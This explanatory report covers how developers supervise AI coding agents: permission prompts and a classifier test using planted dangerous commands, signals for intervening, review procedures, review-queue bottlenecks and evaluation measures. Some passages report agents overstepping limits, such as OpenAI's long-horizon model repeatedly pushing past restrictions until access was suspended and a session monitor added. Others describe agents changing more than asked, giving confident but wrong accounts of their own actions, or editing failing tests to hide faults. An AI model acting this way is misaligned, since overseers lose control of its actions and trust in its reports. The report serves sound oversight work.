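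Users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier account. Anthropic sees this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe commands. The approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully people review. Suppose 30 of 1,000 prompts should be refused. A reviewer who refuses exactly those 30 approves 97%, and so does one who refuses 30 at random without reading any, but the second reviewer stops only about one harmful action on average.

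Anthropic contrasts the 97% with users' 39% rejection rate for plans that Claude presents for approval. Developers may well read plans more closely, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and developers choose the reject option when they want changes. Testing whether people notice danger requires showing them a command known to be dangerous.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers recruited through a research company. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested the classifier on the same commands.

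| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The four inner cells follow from the totals and the two disagreement counts that Anthropic reports. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This fits approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with repeated requests, but the drop may also reflect that people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

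The test is good evidence that people working through a stream of harmless prompts can miss an obvious danger. It is weaker evidence about developers protecting their own production databases, because the testers had no code of their own at risk. It also used only dangerous commands, so it did not measure how many harmless ones either side would have refused. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the 52 real cases often depended on exactly what the user had authorised.

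Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. The percentages also depend on what gets flagged. If the flags include many attempts that the classifier stopped in time, the share of flagged auto mode sessions with real harm falls even if the number of harmful sessions per user stays the same.

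Auto mode changes how Claude Code handles approvals and also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. The agent may therefore guess wrong in some cases where it would otherwise have asked. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### An attention budget

Suppose a developer receives 1,000 permission prompts in a week and spends five seconds on each, or about 83 minutes in total. If the harness could pick out the 20 riskiest and ask her only about those, she could spend a minute on each, twelve times as long as before, and still save more than an hour.

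Whether this makes her safer depends on how the actions are sorted. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 actions are dangerous, and that she catches 30% of dangerous actions with a five-second glance and 90% with a one-minute review.

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions she reviews | Dangerous actions stopped, on average | Dangerous actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A glance at all 1,000 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
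| A minute on each of 20, sorting finds nine of the ten | 9 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| A minute on each of 20, sorting finds six | 6 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| A minute on each of 20, sorting finds three | 3 | 2.7 | 7.3 |

If the sorting flags only three of the ten dangerous actions, she saves an hour but is slightly less safe than before. If it flags six, she is safer than when she glanced at everything, but four dangerous actions still run without anyone looking at them, and one could be the deletion of the shop's order records. The time saved is worthwhile only if the sorting misses little. For harm it cannot reverse, a team should withhold the production password rather than rely on sorting.

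Spot checks are a poor way to test the sorting. If one dangerous action is among the 980 that skipped review, a random sample of 20 has a 2% chance of including it. A more informative test is to run known dangerous commands through the same rules or classifier, in an environment where they cannot do damage, and count how many it flags.

### Watching the agent and stepping in

Approval prompts cover single actions, but a developer who watches the agent work can see when it has gone in the wrong direction. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. They intervened mainly because the agent had misunderstood the task or taken a wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% intervened because the agent was about to run a risky command.

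The agent's own account of its work is unreliable. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that, roughly 10% of the time, the agent was wrong about why it had done something but just as confident as usual. Participants noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run or conversation. The harness can record such signs without relying on the agent's account.

| Signal | What it may mean | First response |
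|---|---|---|
| The run takes several times as long as similar ones | A command has hung, or the agent is repeating itself | Pause and read the last few actions |
| The same test fails after several repairs | The agent is wrong about the cause | Supply the missing fact, or have it report its evidence |
| The agent changes a file that the plan doesn't name | The task has grown, or the plan was incomplete | Ask for the reason before the next edit |
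| The agent edits a test that was failing | The test was wrong, or the agent is hiding the fault | Compare the test with the requirement |
| The agent contradicts an earlier decision | The session has become too long | Save the good work and restart |

Each signal can have a harmless explanation, so it makes sense to pause the agent before undoing anything. But pausing can cause problems too. If the developer interrupts the agent halfway through changing the shop's database, some tables may have the new structure and others the old. She should check the state of the system before giving further instructions.

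Redirecting means keeping the session and correcting the agent. It works best when the agent lacks one specific fact. A message such as "this is wrong, try again" leaves the agent to guess what is wrong. Suppose the agent is still counting incorrect gift-card codes per customer account, despite the corrected plan. The developer reminds it why that can't work and tells it to count by network address, keep the tests it has written, and undo its change to the accounts table.

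Some of the interviewed developers found redirection unreliable. One said that the agent didn't get back on track even with the right context, so they stopped it, improved the prompt and started again. Another found that after 30 minutes to an hour the agent began doing things nobody had asked for. These accounts date from the summer of 2025, and newer models may recover better, but in the 2026 survey 37% of developers said they often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused. A new session leaves the failed attempts out of the model's context. To keep the useful work, developers can commit the pieces that work and put what they have learned into the new prompt.

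Suppose, using invented numbers, that restarting takes 12 minutes. Redirecting the agent takes three, but if that fails, the developer needs another ten minutes to notice and then has to restart. If *q* is the probability that redirection fails, redirecting takes 3 + 22*q* minutes on average, which is quicker than restarting when *q* is below about 41%. After one failed correction, *q* is probably higher for the next attempt, which is a good reason to restart instead of correcting the agent again.

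She can also write the difficult part herself. She first pauses the agent so they don't both edit the same file, and commits its work so the history separates its changes from hers. After her edit, she hands the task back with a short note on what she changed, why, and which lines must stay. She has the agent reread the file and run the tests before it continues. Otherwise it may work from the older version in its context and overwrite her correction.

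### When a sequence of actions needs checking

A series of actions can cause harm even if each one looks harmless. Suppose the web shop's agent copies some real orders into a test file to reproduce a bug. Later it commits its test files, which is routine. The next day it publishes the test suite so that an outside contractor can run it, as the developer asked. Customers' addresses are now public, even though a person approving each step might have seen nothing wrong.

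OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks. During limited internal use, the model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. It sometimes acted outside its limits. Checks on individual actions did not reliably reveal where a sequence of actions was leading, so OpenAI suspended access to the model.

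Before restoring limited access, OpenAI trained the model to retain instructions better over long runs and added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole. If the monitor finds signs that the agent is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and may let the agent continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This is again a company's account of its own system, and OpenAI reports no rates. The first version also interrupted users more often than necessary.

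At each checkpoint of a long run, a developer can compare everything the agent has done with her original request, since reading the latest action isn't enough. She can also check which data the agent has copied, what has left the project, and which permissions it has gained since the start.

### Supervising several agents

Developers who run several agents in parallel have less attention for each one. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 58% found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents. Those who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were also more likely to say they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand, but the association was weak, and either could contribute to the other.

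A rough calculation with invented numbers gives an upper limit on how many agents one developer can oversee. If an agent works alone for 12 minutes and then needs four minutes of her time, including the time she takes to remember what it was doing, each cycle lasts 16 minutes. She can serve 16 / 4 = 4 agents before one has to wait, provided their requests arrive evenly and she does nothing else. A fifth agent only lengthens the queue. If she spends two minutes on each request, the limit rises to 14 / 2 = 7 agents, but each decision gets half the time.

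The developer can shorten each check-in by keeping all waiting requests in one list, with irreversible actions at the top, and by having each agent state its task, last completed step and the decision it needs. Agents need separate test databases as well as separate copies of the files. Otherwise one agent's experiment looks like a bug in another agent's work, and the developer has to investigate both sessions to find the cause.

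When agents delegate to one another, they can also lose track of what the user authorised. A subagent, which works on part of a task for another agent, receives that agent's instructions where a user's request would normally be, so everything in them appears to come from the user. Claude Code's classifier checks the task when the main agent delegates it, while the user's request is still available for comparison, and reviews the subagent's actions before the subagent returns its results. A team whose tools have no such check can include the user's exact words and limits in every delegated task, and have subagents send requests for consequential actions to a person rather than to the agent that delegated the work.

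## Reviewing and accepting the finished change

An agent can stay within its permissions and still write the wrong code. When it finishes, the developer has a diff, a summary and a list of test results, all produced by the agent, and must decide whether to merge the change into the shared codebase.

### A review procedure

The procedure below puts the quickest checks first, so that a change that misses the point goes back before anyone has read it closely.

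1. Compare the change with the request. The developer rereads her own request before she opens the agent's summary, since a fluent summary makes omissions hard to notice. For each acceptance condition, she finds the lines that meet it.
2. Inspect the scope. She compares the list of changed files with the plan and looks for new libraries, changed settings and deleted or weakened tests.
3. Read the risky parts line by line. These include code that handles money, passwords, permissions or personal data, code that deletes anything, and any test the agent changed.
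4. Run independent tests. Their expected results come from the request, or from someone who knows what the program should do, and not from the new code. She runs them herself or has the project's automated checks run them.
5. Check the behaviour. She uses the feature as a customer would, then tries something a customer should not be able to do.
6. Record who accepts responsibility. The pull request names a person and lists what that person checked and left unchecked.

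If no person's name is attached to an agent's pull request, it can sit untouched because nobody considers it theirs. LinearB, which sells tools to software teams, sees this lack of ownership as a central problem, according to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*.

Few changes need every step in full. The table suggests how far to go with three kinds of change.

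| Step | Prototype | Routine fix | Security-sensitive change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the request | Does it show what the demonstration needs? | Every acceptance condition | Every condition, plus a list of what an attacker must not be able to do |
| Inspect the scope | Confirm that it cannot reach real data | Changed files against the plan | Every file, library and setting |
| Read | Little or nothing | The changed logic and tests | Every line, by two people, one of whom did not direct the agent |
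| Run independent tests | None | The existing suite, plus a test that failed before the fix | Tests of forbidden uses, and a security scanner |
| Check the behaviour | Try it once | Repeat the steps that caused the fault | Attack a copy of the system |
| Record responsibility | The developer, with a note that it is not for release | The developer who merges it | A named owner and the second reviewer |

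The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues similarly varied how strictly they reviewed code. One let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. Another, whose software other teams depended on, read and approved every line because colleagues would ask in meetings exactly how the code worked. A third said that an agent's changes to existing code could need stricter review than a person's.

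Requesting corrections adds to a developer's review work because the agent may alter parts she has already approved. Some participants therefore felt they had to review everything again. She can avoid much of this by committing the reviewed version before requesting corrections. She then reads only the difference between the two versions and reruns all the tests, since a small correction can break something elsewhere.

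### Four shortcuts

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that participants often used instead of reading closely. At first, one researcher saw these shortcuts as risky behaviour and another saw them as a way of coping. The researchers eventually described them as imperfect but necessary.

Some developers reviewed the agent's plan and assumed the code matched it. This is reasonable for a small change with a specific plan, especially if the harness lets the agent edit only the files in the plan. It fails when the agent runs into a problem and improvises. Suppose the plan for the fictional web shop's gift-card page says to use the checkout's balance function, but the agent can't get it to work and calculates the balance separately. The plan still looks right, and so does the list of changed files, because the separate calculation is in a file the agent was allowed to edit.

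Skimming was another shortcut. One participant looked over the function names and asked the agent whether any odd ones were needed. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large pull request. Skimming can reveal a missing or unnecessary component and help a reviewer decide what to read, but it is a poor way to find a fault inside a line. The discount-code bug came from one wrong comparison, which would not show up in the function's name or a summary of the function.

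Developers also trusted agents more in areas they knew little about. One relied on the model for the details of an unfamiliar library. Another, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and deciding it "looked legit". Relying on the agent makes sense if the developer can judge the code by its output and undo the change, as with a charting library. It is dangerous when faults appear only under unusual conditions, such as two customers spending the same gift card at the same moment, because a reviewer who doesn't know the language may never think to test for them.

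One participant gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed. If each agent is wrong one time in ten and their errors are independent, both are wrong only one time in a hundred. But if the prompt is misleading, both may misread it in the same way, and their agreement then adds almost no protection against error.

The remaining shortcut was to treat passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One participant argued that if people could guarantee that the tests captured the whole requirement, nobody would need to look at the code. Tests come closest to that guarantee when they predate the change and people have used them for years, as in the translation of Bun, although even those tests missed some faults. Tests offer much less assurance when the agent writes them in the same session as the code.

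### When the tests repeat the mistake

In this invented example, the web shop's developer asks the agent to refund "what the customer paid" for a returned item. A customer has bought two items priced at $60 and $40 with a $20 discount on the whole order, so she paid $80. The agent takes "what the customer paid" to mean the item's listed price. It writes a function and a test:

```python
def refund(item, order):
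    return item.price

def test_refund_on_discounted_order():
    order = Order(prices=[60, 40], discount=20)
    assert refund(order.items[1], order) == 40
```

The test passes, but its expected value of 40 comes from the same misreading as the code. It runs every line of the new function and includes a discount, so a reviewer skimming the test names would think the agent had covered this case. The test would also fail if the developer broke the function on purpose, as a working test should.

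She can find the mistake by starting from the request. A customer who returns everything should get back exactly what they paid, whatever the formula for a single item.

```python
def test_refunds_add_up_to_payment():
    order = Order(prices=[60, 40], discount=20)
    total = sum(refund(item, order) for item in order.items)
    assert total == 80
```

The agent's function refunds $100 in total, so this test fails. If the shop spreads the discount in proportion to price, $12 comes off the $60 item and $8 comes off the $40 item, so the refunds should be $48 and $32.

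The new test would also pass if the code split the discount equally, because refunds of $50 and $30 add up to $80 too. The developer has to choose a rule for splitting the discount and add a test for refunding one item. An agent could help by writing tests in a new session where it sees the request but not the code, though it might misread the request in the same way. A person who works out a few expected results by hand adds information that neither session had.

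### Who reviews agents' pull requests

On many projects, only the person who ran the agent examines its work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, averaged across projects, only about a quarter of agents' pull requests involved anyone besides the author. Pull requests that received a review involved other people more often. In roughly half of the monthly records for individual projects, none of the reviews came from the author alone.

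A developer who reviews a change made by an agent she ran is an independent reviewer only if the agent counts as the author. But she also wrote the request, so if the request was misleading, she may read the result with the same misunderstanding. A colleague who asks what "paid" means is more likely to find the refund error.

Automated reviewers now do much of the reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same repositories. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, a slightly higher share than for people's.

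| Who reviewed it, among reviewed pull requests | Agent's pull request | Person's pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Only AI | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| AI and people | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| Only people | 8.1% | 25.2% |

People took part in about 42% of the reviewed agent pull requests, or 30% of all agent pull requests. Even then, about a quarter of their comments on agents' work were commands to an agent. A maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment, so the records miss some human review.

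The same limitation affects a hand inspection of 364 merged agent pull requests in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026). In 79.1%, the inspectors saw no round of feedback and no commits by a reviewer. They found signs of human involvement in 54 of the 156 merged requests from Copilot and Devin, another coding agent, but in only one of Codex's 167. Corrections that a developer makes during the session, before opening the pull request, don't appear in it, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that Codex's code was better or less closely examined.

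Heavy automation may reduce review by colleagues. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate for those with AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before these tools were in use, to below 30%. Their rate was already low before the tools arrived, so part of the difference between them and other contributors came from the people rather than the agents.

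*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people worked with AI, reviewers gave faster approval and less scrutiny to changes from contributors who owned little of the code than to changes from core members. The pattern was reversed when people wrote changes without AI.

### Why a merge is not proof of quality

Many studies treat a merge as a sign that an agent's code was good. A merge shows that someone with the authority to accept the change accepted it, and that decision depends partly on who holds the authority.

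*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared 1,059 pull requests from agents with 953 from people, on projects with the same maintainers. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' requests and 53% of the people's. Nearly all approved requests were merged in both groups (95% for agents and 96% for people). The groups differed most on unapproved requests, where 61% of the people's but only 12% of the agents' were merged. In most of the human cases, the author had merged their own work.

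Together these figures imply overall merge rates of about 41% for agents and 80% for people. When the researchers counted only merges by someone other than the author, the rates were 39% for agents and 35% for people, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap in overall rates therefore doesn't show that the agents' code was half as good.

Merge rates also vary between agents. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found that projects had merged 81.6% of Codex's fixes but only 42.4% of Copilot's. The two agents' users may have given them different tasks, or checked the code to different degrees before opening the pull request. A rejection doesn't always mean the code was faulty, either. Ehsani and colleagues, cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), annotated rejected agent pull requests by hand and found that the main reasons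 included failed builds and tests, but also duplicate work and reviewers abandoning the request.

Merge time is also hard to interpret. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests in open-source projects merged faster than people's, perhaps because the agents' changes were narrower in scope. Even so, requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. In LinearB's data from 253 organisations, as reported by ETN, agents' changes waited more than five times as long for review as other changes. Both findings can be true, because a request that waits a month and is then closed without merging isn't counted in average merge times.

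User-reported faults, reverts and rework after the merge are better evidence of a change's quality than the team's own approval. A team can link each of these events to the original pull request, though it still won't find every fault this way.

### More pull requests, slower reviews

Agents can increase a company's code output faster than the company can expand its capacity to review it. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied this with data from Jellyfish, a company that measures software teams' work. The sample covered more than 700,000 employees at over 700 companies from 2021 to March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. The researchers used usage data and GitHub activity to determine when each company adopted coding agents. They then compared how companies that adopted at different dates changed over time, according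 to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*.

| Measure | Change after companies adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | Up 30% |
| Pull requests | Up 23% |
| Mean time to merge | Up 49% |
| Comments per pull request | Up 35% |
| Share of requests that reviewers sent back for changes | Nearly doubled |
| Share of employees who review code | Up 14% |
| Tasks and larger features completed | No statistically significant change |

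The average time to merge rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Chen and Stratton concluded that review had become the bottleneck and absorbed the gains from faster coding. They measured completed work by counting the items that teams closed in trackers such as Jira, and found no change in the size or complexity of those items. The change in completed work was not statistically significant, but ordinary variation between companies could hide a modest increase. Agents clearly had a more visible effect on the amount of code than on the amount of finished work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) likewise found that gains in coding only partly reached released software.

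*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines one company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised the number by about 46%. This is less than the full increase because they compared each developer with colleagues in the same month.

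The company now had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It coped mainly by shifting review to AI. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written human comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment.

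These percentages understate the increase in unreviewed code because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, about 11 had no human review. By the end, there were 310 for every original 100, and 32% of them, or about 99, had no human review, nine times as many as at the start.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%, which means the share of pull requests that were not merged rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes was merged. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage. Their measures miss outages, unnoticed faults, fixes by other people and code that has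 become harder to change.

The company's doubled output does not necessarily contradict Chen and Stratton's finding, because a company could double its pull requests without completing many more features. He and colleagues counted pull requests and had no data from an issue tracker, so they could not tell whether the company finished twice as many tasks. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew faster than pull requests overall, and some of them may have repaired recent AI-written code.

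The settings also differ. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new repositories. Adopting AI raised the number of pull requests by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. Gains also grew over time, reaching a doubling only after about nine months of use, so an average over 700 companies at different stages would be lower.

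The company also removed much of the human review that slowed other companies down. UA.News reports that 80% of companies in Chen and Stratton's sample used some AI review by March 2026, but AI wrote only 23.3% of review comments. Even at He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than other changes to go from first human review to merge, after the researchers adjusted for author, month and size. Both studies found that developers produced more code and that review became slower.

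### A queue near its limit

A small increase in pull requests can cause a large increase in waiting. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes how faster coding lengthens review queues and moves the bottleneck from writing code to verifying it. A standard model of a queue shows how sharp the effect can be. If reviewers can handle *C* pull requests a day and *A* arrive, the mean time from arrival to the end of review is

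1 / (*C* − *A*) days.

Multiplying this time by the arrival rate gives the average number of pull requests that are waiting or under review. The following results use an invented capacity of 10 pull requests a day.

| Arrivals per day | Mean time in the system | Average number open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.6 | 2.5 days | 24 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |

A 20% rise from 8 to 9.6 makes the time five times as long. Reviewers with little spare capacity can't catch up after one busy morning before the next.

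The formula assumes that pull requests arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate below capacity. One reviewer, or a team that works like one, reviews them in the order they arrive. Review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The formula also assumes that nobody withdraws a request and that reviewers don't speed up when the queue grows. The results are long-run averages, and at 9.6 arrivals a day the queue could take weeks or months to reach its average length.

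Most of these assumptions don't hold for real teams. If every review took the same time, the mean would rise from 0.3 to 1.3 days, which is shorter than under these assumptions but still a more than fourfold increase. The wait gets longer if several agents finish at once. Time to merge also includes the hours an author spends on corrections, so the formula can't reproduce Chen and Stratton's 49%.

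Larger changes can worsen the backlog because they take longer to review. If each review takes 10% longer, capacity falls from 10 to about 9.1 pull requests a day. With 9.6 arriving each day, the backlog keeps growing by about one every two days. AI-written changes were larger at He and colleagues' company, with a median of 66 lines compared with 41 for other changes.

Reviewers can also shorten the queue by reading less. If quick approvals raise capacity to 12 changes a day, the time per change at 9.6 arrivals a day falls to about 0.4 days, less than before arrivals rose. A manager who tracks only time to merge would see an improvement, so the team also needs to track how much reviewers read.

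### Ways to relieve reviewers

Some field data supports keeping changes small. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites Ehsani and colleagues, who found that projects merged larger agent pull requests less often, and Destefanis and colleagues, who found the same pattern for every agent they studied. The larger pull requests may also have involved harder tasks, so splitting them might not have raised their merge rate to that of the smaller ones.

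Splitting a change also adds work, because a reviewer has to understand the context for each piece. Suppose developers cut every change in half in the queue with 9.6 arrivals a day. If each half takes half as long to review as the whole, 19.2 halves arrive each day and reviewers can handle 20, so the mean time falls from 2.5 days for a whole change to 1.25 days for a half. If each half takes 55% as long as the whole, reviewers can handle only about 18.2 a day and the queue keeps growing. Splitting works best when each piece makes sense by itself, like the gift-card page's balance lookup and its limit on wrong codes.

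The evidence for tying explanations to the code is weaker so far. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that diff tools should show the intent, reasoning and proposed tests beside each change, but they based this idea on interviews and did not test it. Such an explanation would help most if it contained a claim the reviewer could check. Beside the refund function, "Refunds the listed price, ignoring order discounts" would have exposed the mistake, while "Refunds the customer for the returned item" would have made the faulty code look correct.

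The argument for independent tests rests mainly on how they work. A test whose expected result was chosen separately can catch an error that the code and the agent's own tests share, as the refund example shows. The project's automated checks can also rerun the test on later changes, which saves reviewers time. A team with little time can write such tests for totals that must balance, data that must survive an update and actions that customers must never be able to take.

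The evidence on review by another model is mixed. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests. Projects merged 45.2% of those with only AI review, and authors or maintainers abandoned 34.9%. For those with only human review, the figures were 68.4% and 21.6%. Projects may leave less promising changes to the AI reviewers, so the gap doesn't show that AI review causes failure. The quality of the AI's feedback is a more direct reason for concern, because irrelevant comments take up attention that the tool is meant to save. The paper looked more closely at 98 closed requests with only AI review, and in 60.2% of them, no more than 30% of the feedback counted as useful.

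The reviewing model should receive the original request as well as the diff. With only the diff, it might confirm that the refund function returns the listed price but miss that this is the wrong amount. It should not see the first agent's explanation, a precaution that Bun's developer also took. Before relying on the model, a team can plant known faults and count how many it reports. The team can then have the model review everything first and have people read the risky parts, whether or not the model found a problem there.

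A limit on work in progress caps the number of open pull requests. The argument for it comes from the queue calculation. Suppose the web shop's team allows ten open pull requests, and at the limit developers review a colleague's change before giving an agent another task. If this lowers arrivals from 9.6 to 9 a day and raises capacity from 10 to 11, the mean time falls from 2.5 days to half a day. If developers instead keep their agents running and hold back finished changes until a place is free, there are fewer open pull requests but the work waits just as long. The limit also fails if developers respond by putting more into each pull request.

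## Choosing measures and planning a comparison

A team that limits its open pull requests, or has a model do more of its reviewing, needs to know whether the change helped. Most published evaluations of coding agents can't show this, because they have an agent work alone and count how often its code passes the tests. Researchers disagree about whether that solo pass rate is the right thing to improve.

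### The dispute over what to optimise

*Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field treats success on harder benchmarks as a stand-in for practical value. It also argues that agents are now limited by how well people can explain what they want, check the agents' work and redirect it.

Part of their evidence comes from agents' SWE-bench Verified solutions that had passed every test. Two language models compared each solution with the human-written fix. Both models found at least one difference in behaviour in 57% of the solutions, and the share was above half for every agent model. But the judging models had to treat the human fix as correct, so some of these differences may reflect equally reasonable readings of the bug report. Wang and colleagues accept this and see it as a reason for agents to discuss such choices with the user.

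The opposing view is that better agents will make most of this interaction unnecessary. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study at a large software company, describes one imagined future for code review in which people stay firmly involved and another in which agents merge changes with no human involvement.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the second future is plausible. Suppose a 15-minute review catches 60% of faults. If 10% of changes are faulty, 100 reviews take 1,500 minutes and catch six faults, or 250 minutes per fault caught. If only 1% are faulty, that rises to 2,500 minutes, or about 42 hours. Review then saves time only if an escaped fault would take longer than that to deal with.

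Some people at AI companies already work this way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. It also cites a scheme by the creator of Claude Code in which, at the final stage, hundreds or thousands of agents run while people look only at exceptions.

Wang and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that AI will take over coding. They reply that people's effort will move to specifying and evaluating, because many decisions depend on taste or on information only one person has. The second is that studies with people cost too much. They reply that simulated users and data from ordinary use can replace some of these studies. The third is that researchers should improve capability first and leave interaction to product designers. They reply that training for autonomy alone won't produce good collaborators,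 and point out that training on human preferences turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT.

The first reply is right about decisions such as the discount code's time zone, which an agent couldn't work out however skilled it was. But there may not be many such decisions, and an agent that asks one good question and then works alone for a day needs much less supervision than agents do now. A team doesn't have to settle this in advance. It can measure how much human time interaction takes and how much it improves the results. The comparison will show whether an agent working alone produces equally good results for fewer human minutes.

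### Four measures of joint work

Wang and colleagues propose a formula for each of four properties. The versions below simplify their notation, and the examples are invented.

Task alignment is how closely the agent's understanding of a task matches the user's:

alignment = sim(*h*, *a*)

Here *h* is the specification the user has in mind, *a* is the one the agent has inferred, and sim is some measure of similarity. Suppose the web shop's developer wants five things from the gift-card page. The agent has understood four of them and added one she doesn't want. The two lists contain six different items and share four of them, so alignment is 4/6, or 67%. The choice of similarity measure matters a great deal. "Refund the listed price" and "refund the discounted price" differ by one word, but in the earlier refund example they lead to refunds that differ by $8 on a $40 item.

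Steerability is how well the agent changes course when the user steps in:

steerability = average of sim(*t*, *r*) over all interventions

Here *t* is what the agent does after an intervention, and *r* is what it would do if it followed the intervention exactly. For example, the developer tells the agent to count wrong codes by network address, keep its tests and undo its change to the accounts table. The agent does only the first two, so the intervention scores 2/3. If two other interventions score 1 and 1/3, steerability is the average of the three scores, 2/3. Wang and colleagues suggest a second score for whether the agent offers the user a choice at the points where an expert would want one.

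Verifiability is how often the user's judgment of the result agrees with the truth:

verifiability = average agreement between *s* and *y*

If a team uses simple accuracy to measure agreement between the user's verdict on a piece of work (*s*) and the correct verdict (*y*), a developer can score well without reviewing anything. Suppose 16 of 20 changes are correct and four are faulty. A developer who accepts all 20 without reading them is right 80% of the time. So is a colleague who catches three of the four faults but rejects three correct changes. A team therefore needs to report faults caught and false alarms separately.

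Adaptability is how much the agent improves with experience:

adaptability = average of (performance after *k* sessions − performance at the start)

A new agent leaves unrelated code alone in six of ten tasks. After a month of corrections it does so in nine of ten, so its adaptability is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The developer may also have learned to write clearer requests, which would raise the score even if the agent had learned nothing.

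Each formula contains something a researcher can't observe directly.

| Measure | Hard to observe | Workable substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | What the user really wants, including what she will recognise only when she sees it | Conditions she writes beforehand, compared with the agent's restatement of the task |
| Steerability | The ideal response, when several would do | A checklist of what the correction requires, applied to the resulting files |
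| Verifiability | Whether the work is correct | Faults planted on purpose, and tests that someone wrote separately |
| Adaptability | What the agent would have done without its experience | The same tasks with and without its stored notes |

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas need large samples of people's intentions, judgments and interventions, which open research mostly lacks. The four scores also don't measure how much of the developer's time a result takes, so an agent could do well on all of them and still take more time than the work is worth. The scores are most useful for explaining why one arrangement worked better than another.

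### A practical set of measures

To decide which arrangement is better, a team can start with seven simpler measures. Each of them can mislead if used alone.

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Correct completed work | Tasks whose result meets every acceptance condition when another person checks it, out of all tasks started | Easy tasks raise it |
| Human minutes | Everyone's time spent specifying, answering, watching, reviewing and repairing | It falls when people stop reading |
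| Corrections | Each time a person redirects the agent or repairs its work, with the reason | It falls when nobody notices mistakes |
| Escaped faults | Number found after acceptance, by severity | They may take months to appear |
| Delay | Time from the request to a usable result | Careless approval shortens it |
| Developer understanding | Answers to questions about the code, or a small change made without the agent | It also reflects earlier skill |
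| Cost | Charges for models and computing | It looks low if it leaves out failed runs |

The most important measure depends on the work. Delay may matter most for a prototype, while a team working on payment code would look first at escaped faults.

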